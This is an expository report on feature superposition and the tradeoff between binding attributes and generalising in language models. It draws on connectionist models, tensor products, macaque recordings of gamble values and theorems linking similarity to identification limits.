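# Feature superposition and the tradeoff between binding and generalisation in language models

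## Binding, features and the two meanings of superposition

Language models are neural networks that turn text into long vectors of numbers and compute with those vectors. When a text describes several things, the vectors have to record which attributes belong to which thing. This is called *binding*. A network that recorded only colours and shapes could not distinguish "the square is red and the circle is blue" from "the square is blue and the circle is red". How a network can bind attributes is known as the binding problem, which neuroscientists first raised about the brain. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks generalise less well than people do because they cannot flexibly bind information distributed across the network.

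A network also needs to generalise. What it has learned about red from red squares should help it process a red triangle, even if its training included no red triangles. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on "black dog" and "white cat" that then processes "black cat" correctly. Correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation.

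Binding is easier with one kind of code and generalisation with another. A network with a *conjunctive code* has a separate unit for every combination of features, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. It can represent a red square and a blue circle at once without confusing them, but nothing it learns about red squares transfers to red circles. A network with a *factorised code* has one direction for red, shared by all red things. What it learns about red squares then transfers to red circles, but the code may not record which thing was red. Connectionists, who model cognition with artificial neural networks, described this conflict decades ago, and neuroscientists have since measured a version of it in monkeys.

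Language models complicate the old problem because they seem to represent far more properties than their vectors have dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, call this packing *superposition*. It is hard to say whether the same tradeoff applies to it, so that a model that packs properties more tightly loses bindings, gains generality, or both. Part of the difficulty is that connectionists were already using the word "superposition" for something else.

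### Features, the residual stream and attention

At each layer a network produces a vector of numbers, its activation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and researchers usually take each feature to be a direction in the space of possible activations. In the account of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

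h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here each w is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength of that feature on the current input, zero if the feature is absent. The usual example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues say that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and they consider three definitions without firmly committing to any.

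Present-day language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but the paper estimates that halfway through a 50-layer model, it has to carry the output of about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

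In a transformer, information moves between token positions only through attention. An attention head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of what it reads from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A transformer can therefore keep "red square" at one position and "blue circle" at another, rather than combining them in a single vector, and retrieve whichever it needs.

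### Feature superposition and interference

To read a feature off an activation, take the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction. If all the directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the result is exactly the strength of that feature. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually orthogonal directions, however, and a network that represents more features than this must let some of them overlap. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the count alone: more features than dimensions. This is *feature superposition*. Its price is *interference*, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the reading of feature *i* into two parts (leaving noise aside):

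reading of i = (its own strength) + (sum over the other active features of strength × overlap with i)

The second part is the interference. If features A and B have a cosine of 0.1, an input with A at strength 1 and no B gives a reading of 0.1 for B.

The amount of interference depends mostly on how many features are active together. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on overlap. For *d* unit directions in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs of different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, a typical pair of directions at the bound has a cosine of about 0.01. The squared overlaps of one feature with all the others sum to 9 on average, compared with 1 for the feature's own signal, so the reading would be mostly noise if every feature were active. If only a hundred other features are active at strength 1, and overlaps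 are as often positive as negative, the interference shrinks to roughly 0.1. Superposition therefore works best when features are *sparse*, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs.

A nonlinear step can remove much of what remains. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −½. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the true one unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found that similar arrangements emerged when they trained small networks on synthetic data. When the features were dense, a network with two dimensions and five features to store kept only the two most important. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

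It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over from their toy networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still place superposition among the core hypotheses of the field, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it an initial theory that may turn out to be false. The counting argument for superposition is hard to rebut, though. If a model gives a direction to each of the people, places, words and topics it can distinguish, it quickly runs out of orthogonal directions.

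### Four vectors and two scenes

It is tempting to blame interference for failures of binding. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a paper on models that process images together with text, puts forward this hypothesis: if the same neuron fires for "red" and for "square", the model may mix up which object is red. A small example shows that this cannot be the whole story. Give each of four features its own axis:

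red = (1, 0, 0, 0)
blue = (0, 1, 0, 0)
square = (0, 0, 1, 0)
circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Represent an object as the sum of its features, and a scene as the sum of its objects. Then

red square and blue circle: (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)
red circle and blue square: (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

Both scenes give the same vector. The four features have orthogonal directions in four dimensions, so none is in superposition and each reads back as exactly 1, without interference. The binding is still lost, and no later layer can recover it, however large or nonlinear, because a function gives only one output for each input. Rotating the axes so that every neuron responds to both "red" and "square" would make the neurons look mixed, but the directions would stay orthogonal and the same binding information would be missing.

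The example is a new version of an old one. Von der Malsburg's *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* describes Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 version, in which one neuron detects triangles, another squares, a third anything in the upper half of the visual field and a fourth anything in the lower half. A cell that should fire for a square in the upper half will also fire for a triangle above a square, because that scene activates all four neurons. The ambiguity arises only when there is more than one object.

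Attention alone does not remove the difficulty. If the two objects are at separate token positions, the model can access each one separately. But an attention head that gives both positions equal weight averages the two vectors, and the result is (½, ½, ½, ½) for both scenes.

Conversely, binding can survive when there are more features than dimensions. For example, the four combinations (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) can each have their own direction in three dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each pair of directions then has an overlap of −⅓. The sum for "red square and blue circle" is exactly the negative of the sum for "red circle and blue square", so the two scenes are as far apart as they could be. Reading the first scene gives ⅔ for each combination that is present and −⅔ for each that is absent, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to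 zero. Feature superposition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for losing a binding. It could still make losses more likely, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does so in real models.

### Two meanings of superposition

Connectionists use "superposition" to mean that a network adds together the patterns of several items over the same units. *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks* (Garagnani, 2024) treats this as an ability that thinking requires, because mental arithmetic and language comprehension both involve keeping several concepts active at once. The added patterns can also blend into an ambiguous one, which von der Malsburg named the *superposition catastrophe*. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) calls the ambiguous result a "blend pattern", and (1, 1, 1, 1) is an example.

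Interpretability researchers use "superposition" to mean packing many features into fewer dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes it as the idea that a layer of dimension *n* may linearly represent many more than *n* features. Shi and colleagues' definition requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The connectionists considered superposition dangerous because nothing could undo it, so this second condition makes the newer meaning very different from theirs.

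Superposition in the connectionist sense concerns how many items are active at once, while in the interpretability sense it concerns how many features a layer can represent across all inputs, even if hardly any of them occur together. A network that only processed one object at a time could therefore represent thousands of features in superposition without ever running into the superposition catastrophe.

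The two are connected in one way. The more items a model holds in one vector, the more features are active, and in a tightly packed code this means more interference. Enough interference can give different inputs the same vector. In the 120-degree arrangement, for example, three features active at equal strength add up to zero, which is also the vector for an empty input. This problem comes from the number of active features, however, so it differs from the one in the four-vector example, where the readings are perfect.

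### Two kinds of orthogonality

"Orthogonal" also has more than one use. In one, it describes the directions of different attributes, such as colour and shape. These directions cannot all be orthogonal when features outnumber dimensions. Lu and colleagues use the word in this sense when they report that language models combine two concepts more reliably if the concepts' directions are nearly orthogonal.

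The other use describes copies of one attribute in different *roles*. A role is the place an item fills, such as "first object" or "second object", and a network may have one direction for "the first object is red" and another for "the second object is red". The cosine between these two directions is the *subspace correlation*. In the four-vector example, colour and shape are orthogonal, but red has the same direction whichever object is red, so the subspace correlation is 1.

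Giving each object its own dimensions makes the scenes distinct. With eight dimensions, the first four for the first object and the last four for the second, "red square, then blue circle" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), while "red circle, then blue square" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0). Wattenberg and Viégas generalise this by multiplying the first item's vector by one matrix and the second item's by another before adding them. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found something similar in a language model, whose directions for a trait of the current entity are largely orthogonal to those for the same trait of the previous entity.

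The repair has a cost, which a single number captures. Let *x* be how red the first object is and *y* how red the second is, and let *c* be the subspace correlation. A reader that has learned to detect redness in the first object then returns

x + c·y

If c is 0, the second object doesn't affect the reader, but the reader also can't detect redness there, so the network must learn to do that separately. If c is 1, the reader works equally well for both objects, but its output doesn't show which one is red. The term c·y is interference when the task is to keep the objects apart, and generalisation when the task is to apply what was learned about one object to the other. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about how monkeys' brains represent the values of two gambles, and proposes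 that intermediate values of c allow some binding and some generalisation.

The slogan "orthogonal codes bind, overlapping codes generalise" holds only for this second kind of orthogonality. Overlap between the codes for "red" and "square" doesn't help generalisation in the same way, because nothing a model learns about redness should apply to squareness. Every later argument about superposition and binding depends on this distinction, because measuring one kind of orthogonality doesn't establish the other.

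They are not independent in practice, however. Keeping separate copies of features for separate roles adds directions that must fit into the same residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that two roles double the number of features, which increases the error in reading them back, and that longer lists make this worse. A model that binds by keeping copies apart may therefore pack its features more tightly. Superposition would then be a consequence of binding, whereas *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* suggests that it may be a cause of binding failure.

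There are three current views of how packing, binding and generalisation relate. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bound by semanticity* that universal laws tie generalisation to a loss in the ability to tell items apart, and that a language model that generalises by similarity is not exempt, however it packs its features. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that superposition competes with composition, the free combining of features, for the same limited space, though a network can mix the two when its features are sparse. The third view is that transformers largely avoid the conflict because they bind by keeping entities at separate token positions and by attaching labels such as binding IDs, vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as a pair.

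## The tradeoff between binding and generalisation in connectionist networks and brains

The most direct way to bind attributes is to have a unit for every combination, but the number of units then grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With K attributes that can each take n values, a conjunctive code needs nᴷ units, while a factorised code needs n × K. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 conjunctive units or 20 factorised ones. Five attributes with ten values each need 100,000 conjunctive units or 50 factorised ones. Conjunctive codes also transfer poorly, as described earlier. A factorised code avoids both problems but doesn't represent which attributes belong together.

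Many early networks kept track of which item filled which role by giving each role its own set of units. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. It took in seven letters at a time, with a separate pool of units for each position, so the position of each letter was unambiguous. However, an "e" in the third position shared no input units with an "e" in the fourth, so what the network learned in the connections from one pool did not carry over to those from the other.

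### Tensor products

Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, looked for a code that could bind without private pools. In his scheme, each role and each filler (the item that occupies a role) has a vector. The network represents a binding as the *tensor product* f ⊗ r of the filler vector f and the role vector r. If f has n entries and r has m, the tensor product consists of all n × m products of an entry of f with an entry of r. To represent several bindings, the network adds their tensor products.

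For example, let red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Then

red first, blue second: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
blue first, red second: (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The two scenes now have different vectors. To find out what fills the first role, the network multiplies the stored list by the vector for that role. If the role vectors have length 1 and a cosine of c, the result is

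f₁ + c·f₂

This has the same form as the reading x + c·y in the previous section. If the role vectors are orthogonal, c is 0 and the network recovers the first filler exactly. If they overlap, the network can still recover it exactly with a different set of readout vectors, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky shows that recovery is exact until a structure exceeds the network's capacity, and that accuracy then declines gradually.

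The scheme includes the older codes as special cases. If each role vector has a single nonzero entry, in a different position for each role, the tensor product is a set of separate pools, as in NETtalk. If all the role vectors are the same, it reduces to a factorised code with no binding.

Binding fillers to roles with tensor products requires many dimensions. Fillers with 1,000 dimensions and ten independent roles need 10,000 dimensions. If a filler can itself be a structure with ten roles, as a clause can be part of a sentence, the product of three vectors needs 100,000.

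Two cognitive psychologists made a more basic objection. Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, argued that a symbol should stay the same whatever its role, and that tensor products violate this. Their argument uses a formula for the similarity of two tensor products:

cos(f ⊗ r, f′ ⊗ r′) = cos(f, f′) × cos(r, r′)

When the same filler appears in two roles, the first factor is 1, so the similarity is the cosine between the role vectors. If the roles are orthogonal, the representation of "John" in "John loves Mary" has zero similarity to that of "John" in "Mary loves John". Holyoak and Hummel conclude that a tensor product must sacrifice the identity of the things it binds to the extent that it preserves the binding. In this report's terms, the cosine between the role vectors is the subspace correlation, so the choice of role vectors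 sets the balance between binding and generalisation.

A network can save dimensions by compressing the tensor product into a shorter vector, for instance by summing its entries along diagonals. But many different tensors then give the same vector, so recovering the bindings is ill-posed. This resembles feature superposition because more possible bindings share fewer dimensions, and each adds error when the others are read out.

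Holyoak and Hummel preferred to bind roles and fillers by the timing of neural firing. In their model of "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in sync with the units for "lover", and at other moments the units for Mary fire in sync with those for "beloved". The same units represent John in every role, as in a factorised code, and their timing binds him to a particular role. Because these firing patterns are brief, Holyoak and Hummel accept that long-term memory needs a static code, which could be conjunctive.

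### Conjunctions that generalise

The same authors doubted that networks without explicit roles could generalise the way people do. They cite a story-comprehension network trained on a million short texts about people driving to places such as a restaurant or a beach. When its input said that George had decided to go to the airport, the network typically had him drive to the restaurant or the beach. It had learned particular destinations but not the rule that people drive to the place they have decided to visit.

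O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, replied that the case against conjunctive codes assumes one unit per combination. A *coarse-coded* unit responds to several combinations, and the network identifies a scene from the pattern over many such units. Their smallest example has three colours, three shapes and one unit for each. The 18 scenes with two objects that differ in both colour and shape form nine pairs, and the two scenes in each pair activate the same units. Adding a seventh unit that fires if the scene contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle resolves all nine ambiguities, because it fires for exactly one scene in each pair.

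A fully conjunctive code would need nine units here, so the mostly factorised code saves few units. The gain in generalisation is larger, because the unit for red still responds to every red object, and what the network learns about one red object still transfers to others. A mostly factorised code can therefore bind features if it includes a few conjunctive units. Relying on a single conjunctive unit is fragile, however, because noise in that unit could swap the two objects. O'Reilly and Busby expect realistic networks to have many partly redundant conjunctive units.

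They then tested whether a network would learn such a code. The network saw two objects on a four-by-four grid, one beside or above the other, and answered questions about what was where and how the objects were related. Each object was a pair of active features out of eight. The 26 objects used in training allowed 62,400 possible inputs, and the network had 200 hidden units (units between its input and output). On familiar objects in new places, it was roughly 95% correct after training on about a quarter of the inputs and about 80% correct after training on a tenth. On two objects it had never seen, its error rate levelled off at about 15% however much it trained.

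This refutes the claim that a network with conjunctive units can't generalise, but the generalisation may not have come from those units. Many hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to a location whatever the object, or to an object's features wherever it was. The second group is factorised and could have produced much of the generalisation. The test was also fairly easy, because the new objects were new pairs of familiar features. The best learning method, which added competition between units and a rule that strengthens connections between co-active units, generalised about twice as well as a standard alternative.

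### Networks that hold several words

O'Reilly and Busby aimed to achieve binding with broadly responsive units. Other networks have developed narrowly selective units when their task required them to hold several items at once. The recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* had to represent several words at once over the same units. It learned *localist* units, each responding to a single letter or word, and it learned more of them as the number of simultaneous words rose. The University of Bristol's illustration of the finding has one unit for MONICA and another for JOEY. Activating both units identifies both names unambiguously, so the superposition catastrophe does not arise.

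A word unit is a conjunctive unit for the word's letters, so one would expect such a network to do badly with new words. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, found that this depended on the training. They built artificial words from 30 speech sounds, ten each for the beginning, middle and end, which made 1,000 possible words. They then trained networks with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of these words in order, one with a vocabulary of 30 words and another with 300, until each could recall lists of six familiar words half the time. The network trained on 30 words failed almost completely on new words, whereas the one trained on 300 recalled them very well.

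The successful networks had localist codes, and removing hidden units one at a time supported this finding. Among older networks, those that had succeeded on new items also relied on localist codes, while those that had failed relied on distributed codes, in which each item is a pattern over many shared units. These results contradict the common view that generalisation requires distributed codes.

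It is less of a problem for the tradeoff, because a selective unit can still be reusable. A unit for the sound "c" can be reused in any new word that begins with it, unlike a unit for the word "cat". Before running their simulations, Bowers and colleagues suggested that networks that generalise might learn units for individual sounds. The effect of vocabulary size fits that explanation. With 30 words, each sound occurs in about three, so a network can manage by memorising words, but with 300, each sound occurs in about thirty.

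### Deriving the tradeoff

A small model shows how strongly binding and generalisation conflict. Suppose that a network stores two values, a for the first role and b for the second, as

h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + noise

Here v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors with cosine c, the subspace correlation, and the noise has variance s² in every direction. To recover both values, a reader can use least squares, which picks the a and b that best reproduce h. The variance of its error in each value is

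s² / (1 − c²)

As c approaches 1, the two directions become parallel and the error grows without limit. The reader from the previous section, which learned from the first role alone, returns a + c·b on average, so c is also the fraction of the signal that generalises to the second role.

The variance of each value understates the harm to binding. Telling which role has the larger value requires the difference a − b, and the least-squares error in that difference has variance 2s²/(1 − c). The error in the sum a + b has variance 2s²/(1 + c), which falls as c rises.

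| Subspace correlation c | Variance of each value | Variance of a − b | Fraction of signal that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × s² | 2 × s² | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 × s² | 4 × s² | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 × s² | 20 × s² | 0.9 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the network's estimate of the total is still very accurate, but its estimate of how the total divides between the roles is poor, which is the numerical form of a binding error. The table also shows that further transfer adds more variance at higher correlations. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 gives half the possible transfer and increases the variance in each value by a third, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds less transfer and almost quadruples the variance.

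How much this tradeoff matters depends on the noise. Let each value be +1 or −1, and let the correlation c be 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a reader choosing between "first high, second low" and the reverse is wrong 16% of the time, and a transferred reader mistakes high for low 31% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.25 and the correlation stays the same, the error rates drop to about 0.003% and 2%. Lowering the noise reduces both kinds of error unless c is 0, where the transferred reader stays at chance, or 1, where no reader can tell the roles apart.

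Spare dimensions help in another way. Each role's vector can have a part that all roles share and a part of its own:

v₁ = √c·u + √(1 − c)·p₁
v₂ = √c·u + √(1 − c)·p₂

where u, p₁ and p₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is still c, but now the shared direction u carries what generalises and the private directions carry the binding. With more roles, each needs a private direction, and the arrangement pays off if the reader trains on several of them. The simplest reader that returns the correct value for k roles, when trained on them one at a time, returns this fraction of the value in a new role:

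k·c / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

With a correlation of c = 0.5, transfer is 0.5 after training on one role, 0.8 after four and 0.9 after nine. When all the roles are full, the variance in reading each value never exceeds 2s². A network with enough dimensions and varied training can therefore transfer well at a moderate correlation.

Feature superposition adds noise to the model, because interference from other features that share the same dimensions increases s². In the earlier example of 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, a hundred active features produced interference of about 0.1. If this interference acts as random noise, it would cause practically no swaps even when the role codes have a correlation of 0.9. A thousand active features would produce interference of about 0.3, and the swap rate would be under 0.1% at a correlation of 0.5 but 8% at 0.9. In this model, tight packing by itself has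 little effect on binding, but it causes swaps when many features are active and the codes for different roles are nearly parallel.

### Two gambles in the monkey brain

Johnston and colleagues looked for this compromise in six rhesus macaques choosing between gambles. A coloured bar appeared on one side of a screen for 400 milliseconds and showed the size of a juice reward and the chance of winning it. After a 600-millisecond gap, a second bar appeared on the other side. Then both bars returned, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. To choose well, the monkey had to link each value to the correct side. The monkeys picked the better offer on about 82% of trials.

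The recordings covered 929 neurons in five brain regions involved in reward: the orbitofrontal cortex, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the pregenual and posterior parts of the cingulate cortex, and the ventral striatum. In each region, between 10% and 19% of neurons had conjunctive responses, meaning that their response to value depended on the side in a way that adding separate effects of value and side couldn't explain.

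The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron's firing rate changed with the value of a left offer, and did the same for right offers. The two resulting lists of slopes, with one entry per neuron, are the directions for left value and right value. The subspace correlation is the correlation between these lists. Noise alone would push it below 1 even if the true directions were identical, so the researchers compared repeated estimates of the same direction, left with left and right with right, to find the highest correlation possible given the noise.

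The correlation between left and right was below this ceiling in all five regions, so the monkeys' brains did not use one common code for value. It was above zero in every region except the posterior cingulate, so most regions did not use entirely separate codes either. One limitation is that the researchers recorded most of the neurons in different sessions but pooled them as if they had been recorded at the same time.

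Their theory of errors starts with four points in the space of neural activity: high and low value, on the left and on the right. In a factorised code these form a rectangle. The theory adds a displacement to each corner, in a direction of its own, which is the conjunctive part. Let L be the length of the rectangle's value side and N the distance between two corners that comes from their displacements. Then

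subspace correlation = L² / (L² + N²)

Two scenes that differ only in which side has the high value have the same rectangular part, so only the displacements separate them. A reader confuses them when the noise exceeds N/(√2·s) standard deviations. A reader that learned value from left offers misjudges right offers when the noise exceeds

L² / (2s·√(L² + N²))

standard deviations, leaving aside errors in estimating the four points. For values of +1 and −1, these formulas give the same error rates as the two-value model above.

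A code can have a high subspace correlation and still bind reliably if its conjunctive part, N, is large compared with the noise. Suppose L and N are both 4s. The correlation is 0.5, swaps occur about 0.2% of the time and transfer errors about 8%. If L increases to 12s, the correlation rises to 0.9 and transfer errors practically vanish, but swaps stay at 0.2% because N has not changed. A high correlation measured in a network is therefore not enough to predict binding errors. Binding and generalisation do conflict when the total strength of the code is fixed, because any increase in L then reduces N. Johnston and colleagues also find that codes with few errors of both types become harder to achieve as the number of attributes, or of values per attribute, grows.

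For the monkeys, the theory predicted fewer swaps than chance in every region except the ventral striatum. The orbitofrontal, ventromedial and pregenual regions fell near the middle of the tradeoff, with low predicted rates of both swap and generalisation errors. The posterior cingulate leaned towards binding and the ventral striatum towards generalisation. The researchers checked the predicted generalisation errors by training a classifier on left offers and testing it on right ones, and its error rates almost matched the predictions. They could not observe swaps directly, so the predicted swap rates remain untested.

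Where each region lies between the extremes is less certain than the overall finding. An earlier version of the study, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2022), analysed the same number of neurons and found a reliable conjunctive part in the ventral striatum but none in the pregenual cingulate. The 2023 version reverses this. It is also inconsistent about the posterior cingulate, which has a significant shared component in the results but is described in the discussion as the only region without an abstract code for value. In both versions, the correlations in the other four regions lie between the extremes.

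While the second offer was on the screen, the value of the first was still readable in every region except the ventral striatum. The directions for the current and remembered values were orthogonal in every region, much like the codes for the current and previous entity that Bogdan and Lindsey found in a language model. Johnston and colleagues had expected partial overlap between these directions too. They suggest that full separation could help the brain compute the difference between the two offers just before the choice.

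### Do overlapping codes cause mistakes?

If separate directions bind values to sides, a monkey should choose the worse offer more often when those directions overlap more. Johnston and colleagues tested this in 2022 by comparing recording sessions. Monkeys chose the worse offer more often in sessions with a higher subspace correlation. The correlation between these two measures was 0.15 to 0.21 in the three regions with enough simultaneous recordings, which accounts for only 2% to 4% of the variation between sessions. It appeared only in the delay after each offer, not while the offer was visible.

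The 2023 version compares individual trials. Johnston and colleagues trained a decoder on neural activity to identify which side had the better offer, using only trials on which the monkey chose correctly. When the monkey chose wrongly, activity in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex indicated the correct side less clearly, though activity in the pregenual cingulate did not show this effect. A decoder for whether the first or second offer was better showed no such difference. They take this as a sign that value had become attached to the wrong side.

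Another explanation is that the decoder may have partly learned to detect the upcoming eye movement, because the monkey chose the better side on every trial used for training. Its output would then shift on wrong choices even if the monkey had bound both values correctly and erred for some other reason. The data are also limited, with twelve usable sessions in total and only two from the posterior cingulate.

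Another prediction does not depend on that decoder. The neural activity for two high offers was hard to tell apart from the activity when their sides were swapped. The same was true of two low offers, but less so of one high and one low offer. The monkeys should therefore make more mistakes when both offers are high or both are low, and they did, even when the difference in expected value was the same. This fits the theory, but none of the experiments changed the overlap and measured the effect on choices, so it shows only that confusable codes and wrong choices occur under the same conditions.

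Work on human and mouse brains suggests that the balance between binding and generalisation can vary with the task. Liang, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct roles of hippocampus and neocortex in symbolic compositional generalization*, scanned people who had to combine a shape and a colour to infer a location. The hippocampus appeared to keep the individual attributes distinct in a high-dimensional code. In three cortical areas, the activity pattern for a new combination could be predicted by adding the patterns for its familiar parts, as a factorised code would allow. A single region can also use both types of code. Boyle, Posani and colleagues (2024), in *Tuned geometries of hippocampal representations meet the computational demands of social memory*, found that area CA2 of the mouse hippocampus represents unfamiliar mice in a low-dimensional code that generalises across them, and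 littermates in a higher-dimensional code that can distinguish separate encounters.

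## The view that the tradeoff holds for every network that generalises by similarity

The gamble experiments concerned one attribute, value, in two roles. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that the conflict between binding and generalisation is much more general and affects any brain or network that represents similar things in similar ways. Their argument starts from an observation by the psychologist George Miller, who noted in 1956 that people can hold about seven random digits in mind and can reliably tell apart about the same number of tones that differ only in pitch. Miller suspected a coincidence. Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that both limits result from the ability to generalise, and call this the "curse of generalization".

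They describe two ways codes can overlap. In a semantic code, similar values have similar representations, so orange lies close to red, and someone who knows that red berries are poisonous will be wary of orange ones. In a factorised code, which they call compositional, different items share the same parts. Both kinds of overlap make items easier to confuse when there is noise. For example, if a thousand values have random codes of 1,000 bits each, any two codes differ by about 500 bits. If the codes are instead spaced evenly along a line, neighbouring values differ by a single bit, and an error in that bit turns one value into the next.

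Frankland and colleagues simulated this with items that had two attributes, such as colour and position, each with 256 possible values. The similarity between two values fell exponentially with the distance between them. In the first test, the simulated agent had to choose which of two items was more similar to a new value. In the second, it received one attribute of an item in a set and had to report the item's other attribute. The agent did best on the first test when similarity was moderately broad, but any broadening made it worse at the second. With very narrow similarity, it could pick out one item among 256, which takes 8 bits of information. As similarity broadened, its performance fell towards a limit of about 3 bits, enough to pick out one item among eight, however large the set was.

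The agent recorded the bindings correctly, storing each item's colour next to its position. It failed because the cue was ambiguous. When asked for the colour at position 12, it sometimes retrieved the item at position 13. Frankland and colleagues found similar limits in a neural network that bound attributes by strengthening connections between units, and in a version that used tensor products.

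They see two ways around the limit. With enough practice, a brain or network can form conjunctive codes for combinations that occur often. It can also process items one at a time, which avoids the interference but takes longer. Their claim is therefore about how many new things a system can process at once, and they expect the limit to apply to transformers too, despite the models' size.

### Two tasks and a resolution

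Nurisso and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. They treat items as points in a space, such as hues on a colour circle, and assume that the network has a function g that measures the similarity of any two points. Given several items and a *probe*, the network chooses item i with probability

g(item i, probe) / (sum of g(item, probe) over all the items)

In the *similarity task*, the probe is a new point and the network must choose the item closest to it. The probability of success, pS, measures generalisation. In the *identification task*, the probe is a copy of one of the items and the network must choose that item. The probability of success is pI.

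These definitions alone do not create a conflict. Suppose similarity is e^(−100d), where d is distance, and two items lie 0.2 and 0.3 from the probe. The network would prefer the closer item by about 22,000 to 1 and would do equally well at identification. But the two similarities are roughly two billionths and a tenth of a trillionth, so even slight noise would swamp them. The theory therefore includes a *resolution* ε, the distance beyond which similarity is lost in noise. A larger ε means similarity can be detected at greater distances, which is almost the opposite of what "high resolution" usually means.

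In the simplest case, similarity is 1 within ε and 0 beyond it, and the space is homogeneous, so the same share b of the space lies within ε of every point. With two items, both results take only a few steps to derive:

- In the identification task, the matching item always has similarity 1. The other item also has similarity 1 with probability b, and the network then has to guess. Hence pI = 1 − b/2.
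- In the similarity task, exactly one item lies within ε of the probe with probability 2b(1 − b), and the network correctly chooses it. Otherwise it guesses. Hence pS = ½ + b − b².

| Share of the space within ε (b) | Similarity task (pS) | Identification task (pI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Up to b = 0.5, the network gets better at one task as it gets worse at the other, though not at a constant rate. Beyond that point it gets worse at both, because both items are usually within range of the probe. In a space with crowded and empty regions, b varies from point to point, and pS falls by the variance of b.

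The cost of similarity grows with the number of items. For n items,

pI = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (n·b)

With b = 0.5, identification succeeds 75% of the time with two items, 47% with four and 20% with ten. For long lists the success rate is close to 1/(b·n), because on average a share b of the other items lies within range of the probe, and the network can only guess among these and the correct one. Pure guessing succeeds 1/n of the time, so a network with b = 0.5 is never more than twice as good as chance. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this is why large models have trouble with scenes that contain many objects.

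### How universal the laws are

The curve relating pS and pI is the same for every homogeneous space when similarity is either 1 or 0, but it depends on the shape of the similarity function. If similarity instead falls linearly from 1 to 0 as distance grows to ε, then on a circle with b = 0.5 the similarity score is 0.80 and the identification score is 0.85. Both are better than the 0.75 in the table, because an exact match now has a higher similarity than a near one.

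A network could exploit this slope further by choosing differently. Suppose the correct item has similarity 1 and a close rival has 0.9. A network that chooses between them in proportion to similarity is right only 53% of the time. Attention heads weight items by the exponential of a score, and training can scale the scores up. If the scores are 50 times the similarities, the correct item gets about 150 times its rival's weight, or over 99% of the total. With graded similarity and little noise, one code can therefore support both tasks almost perfectly. The conflict depends on how much noise there is and where similarity becomes flat, much as noise determined the error rates in the previous section's two-value model.

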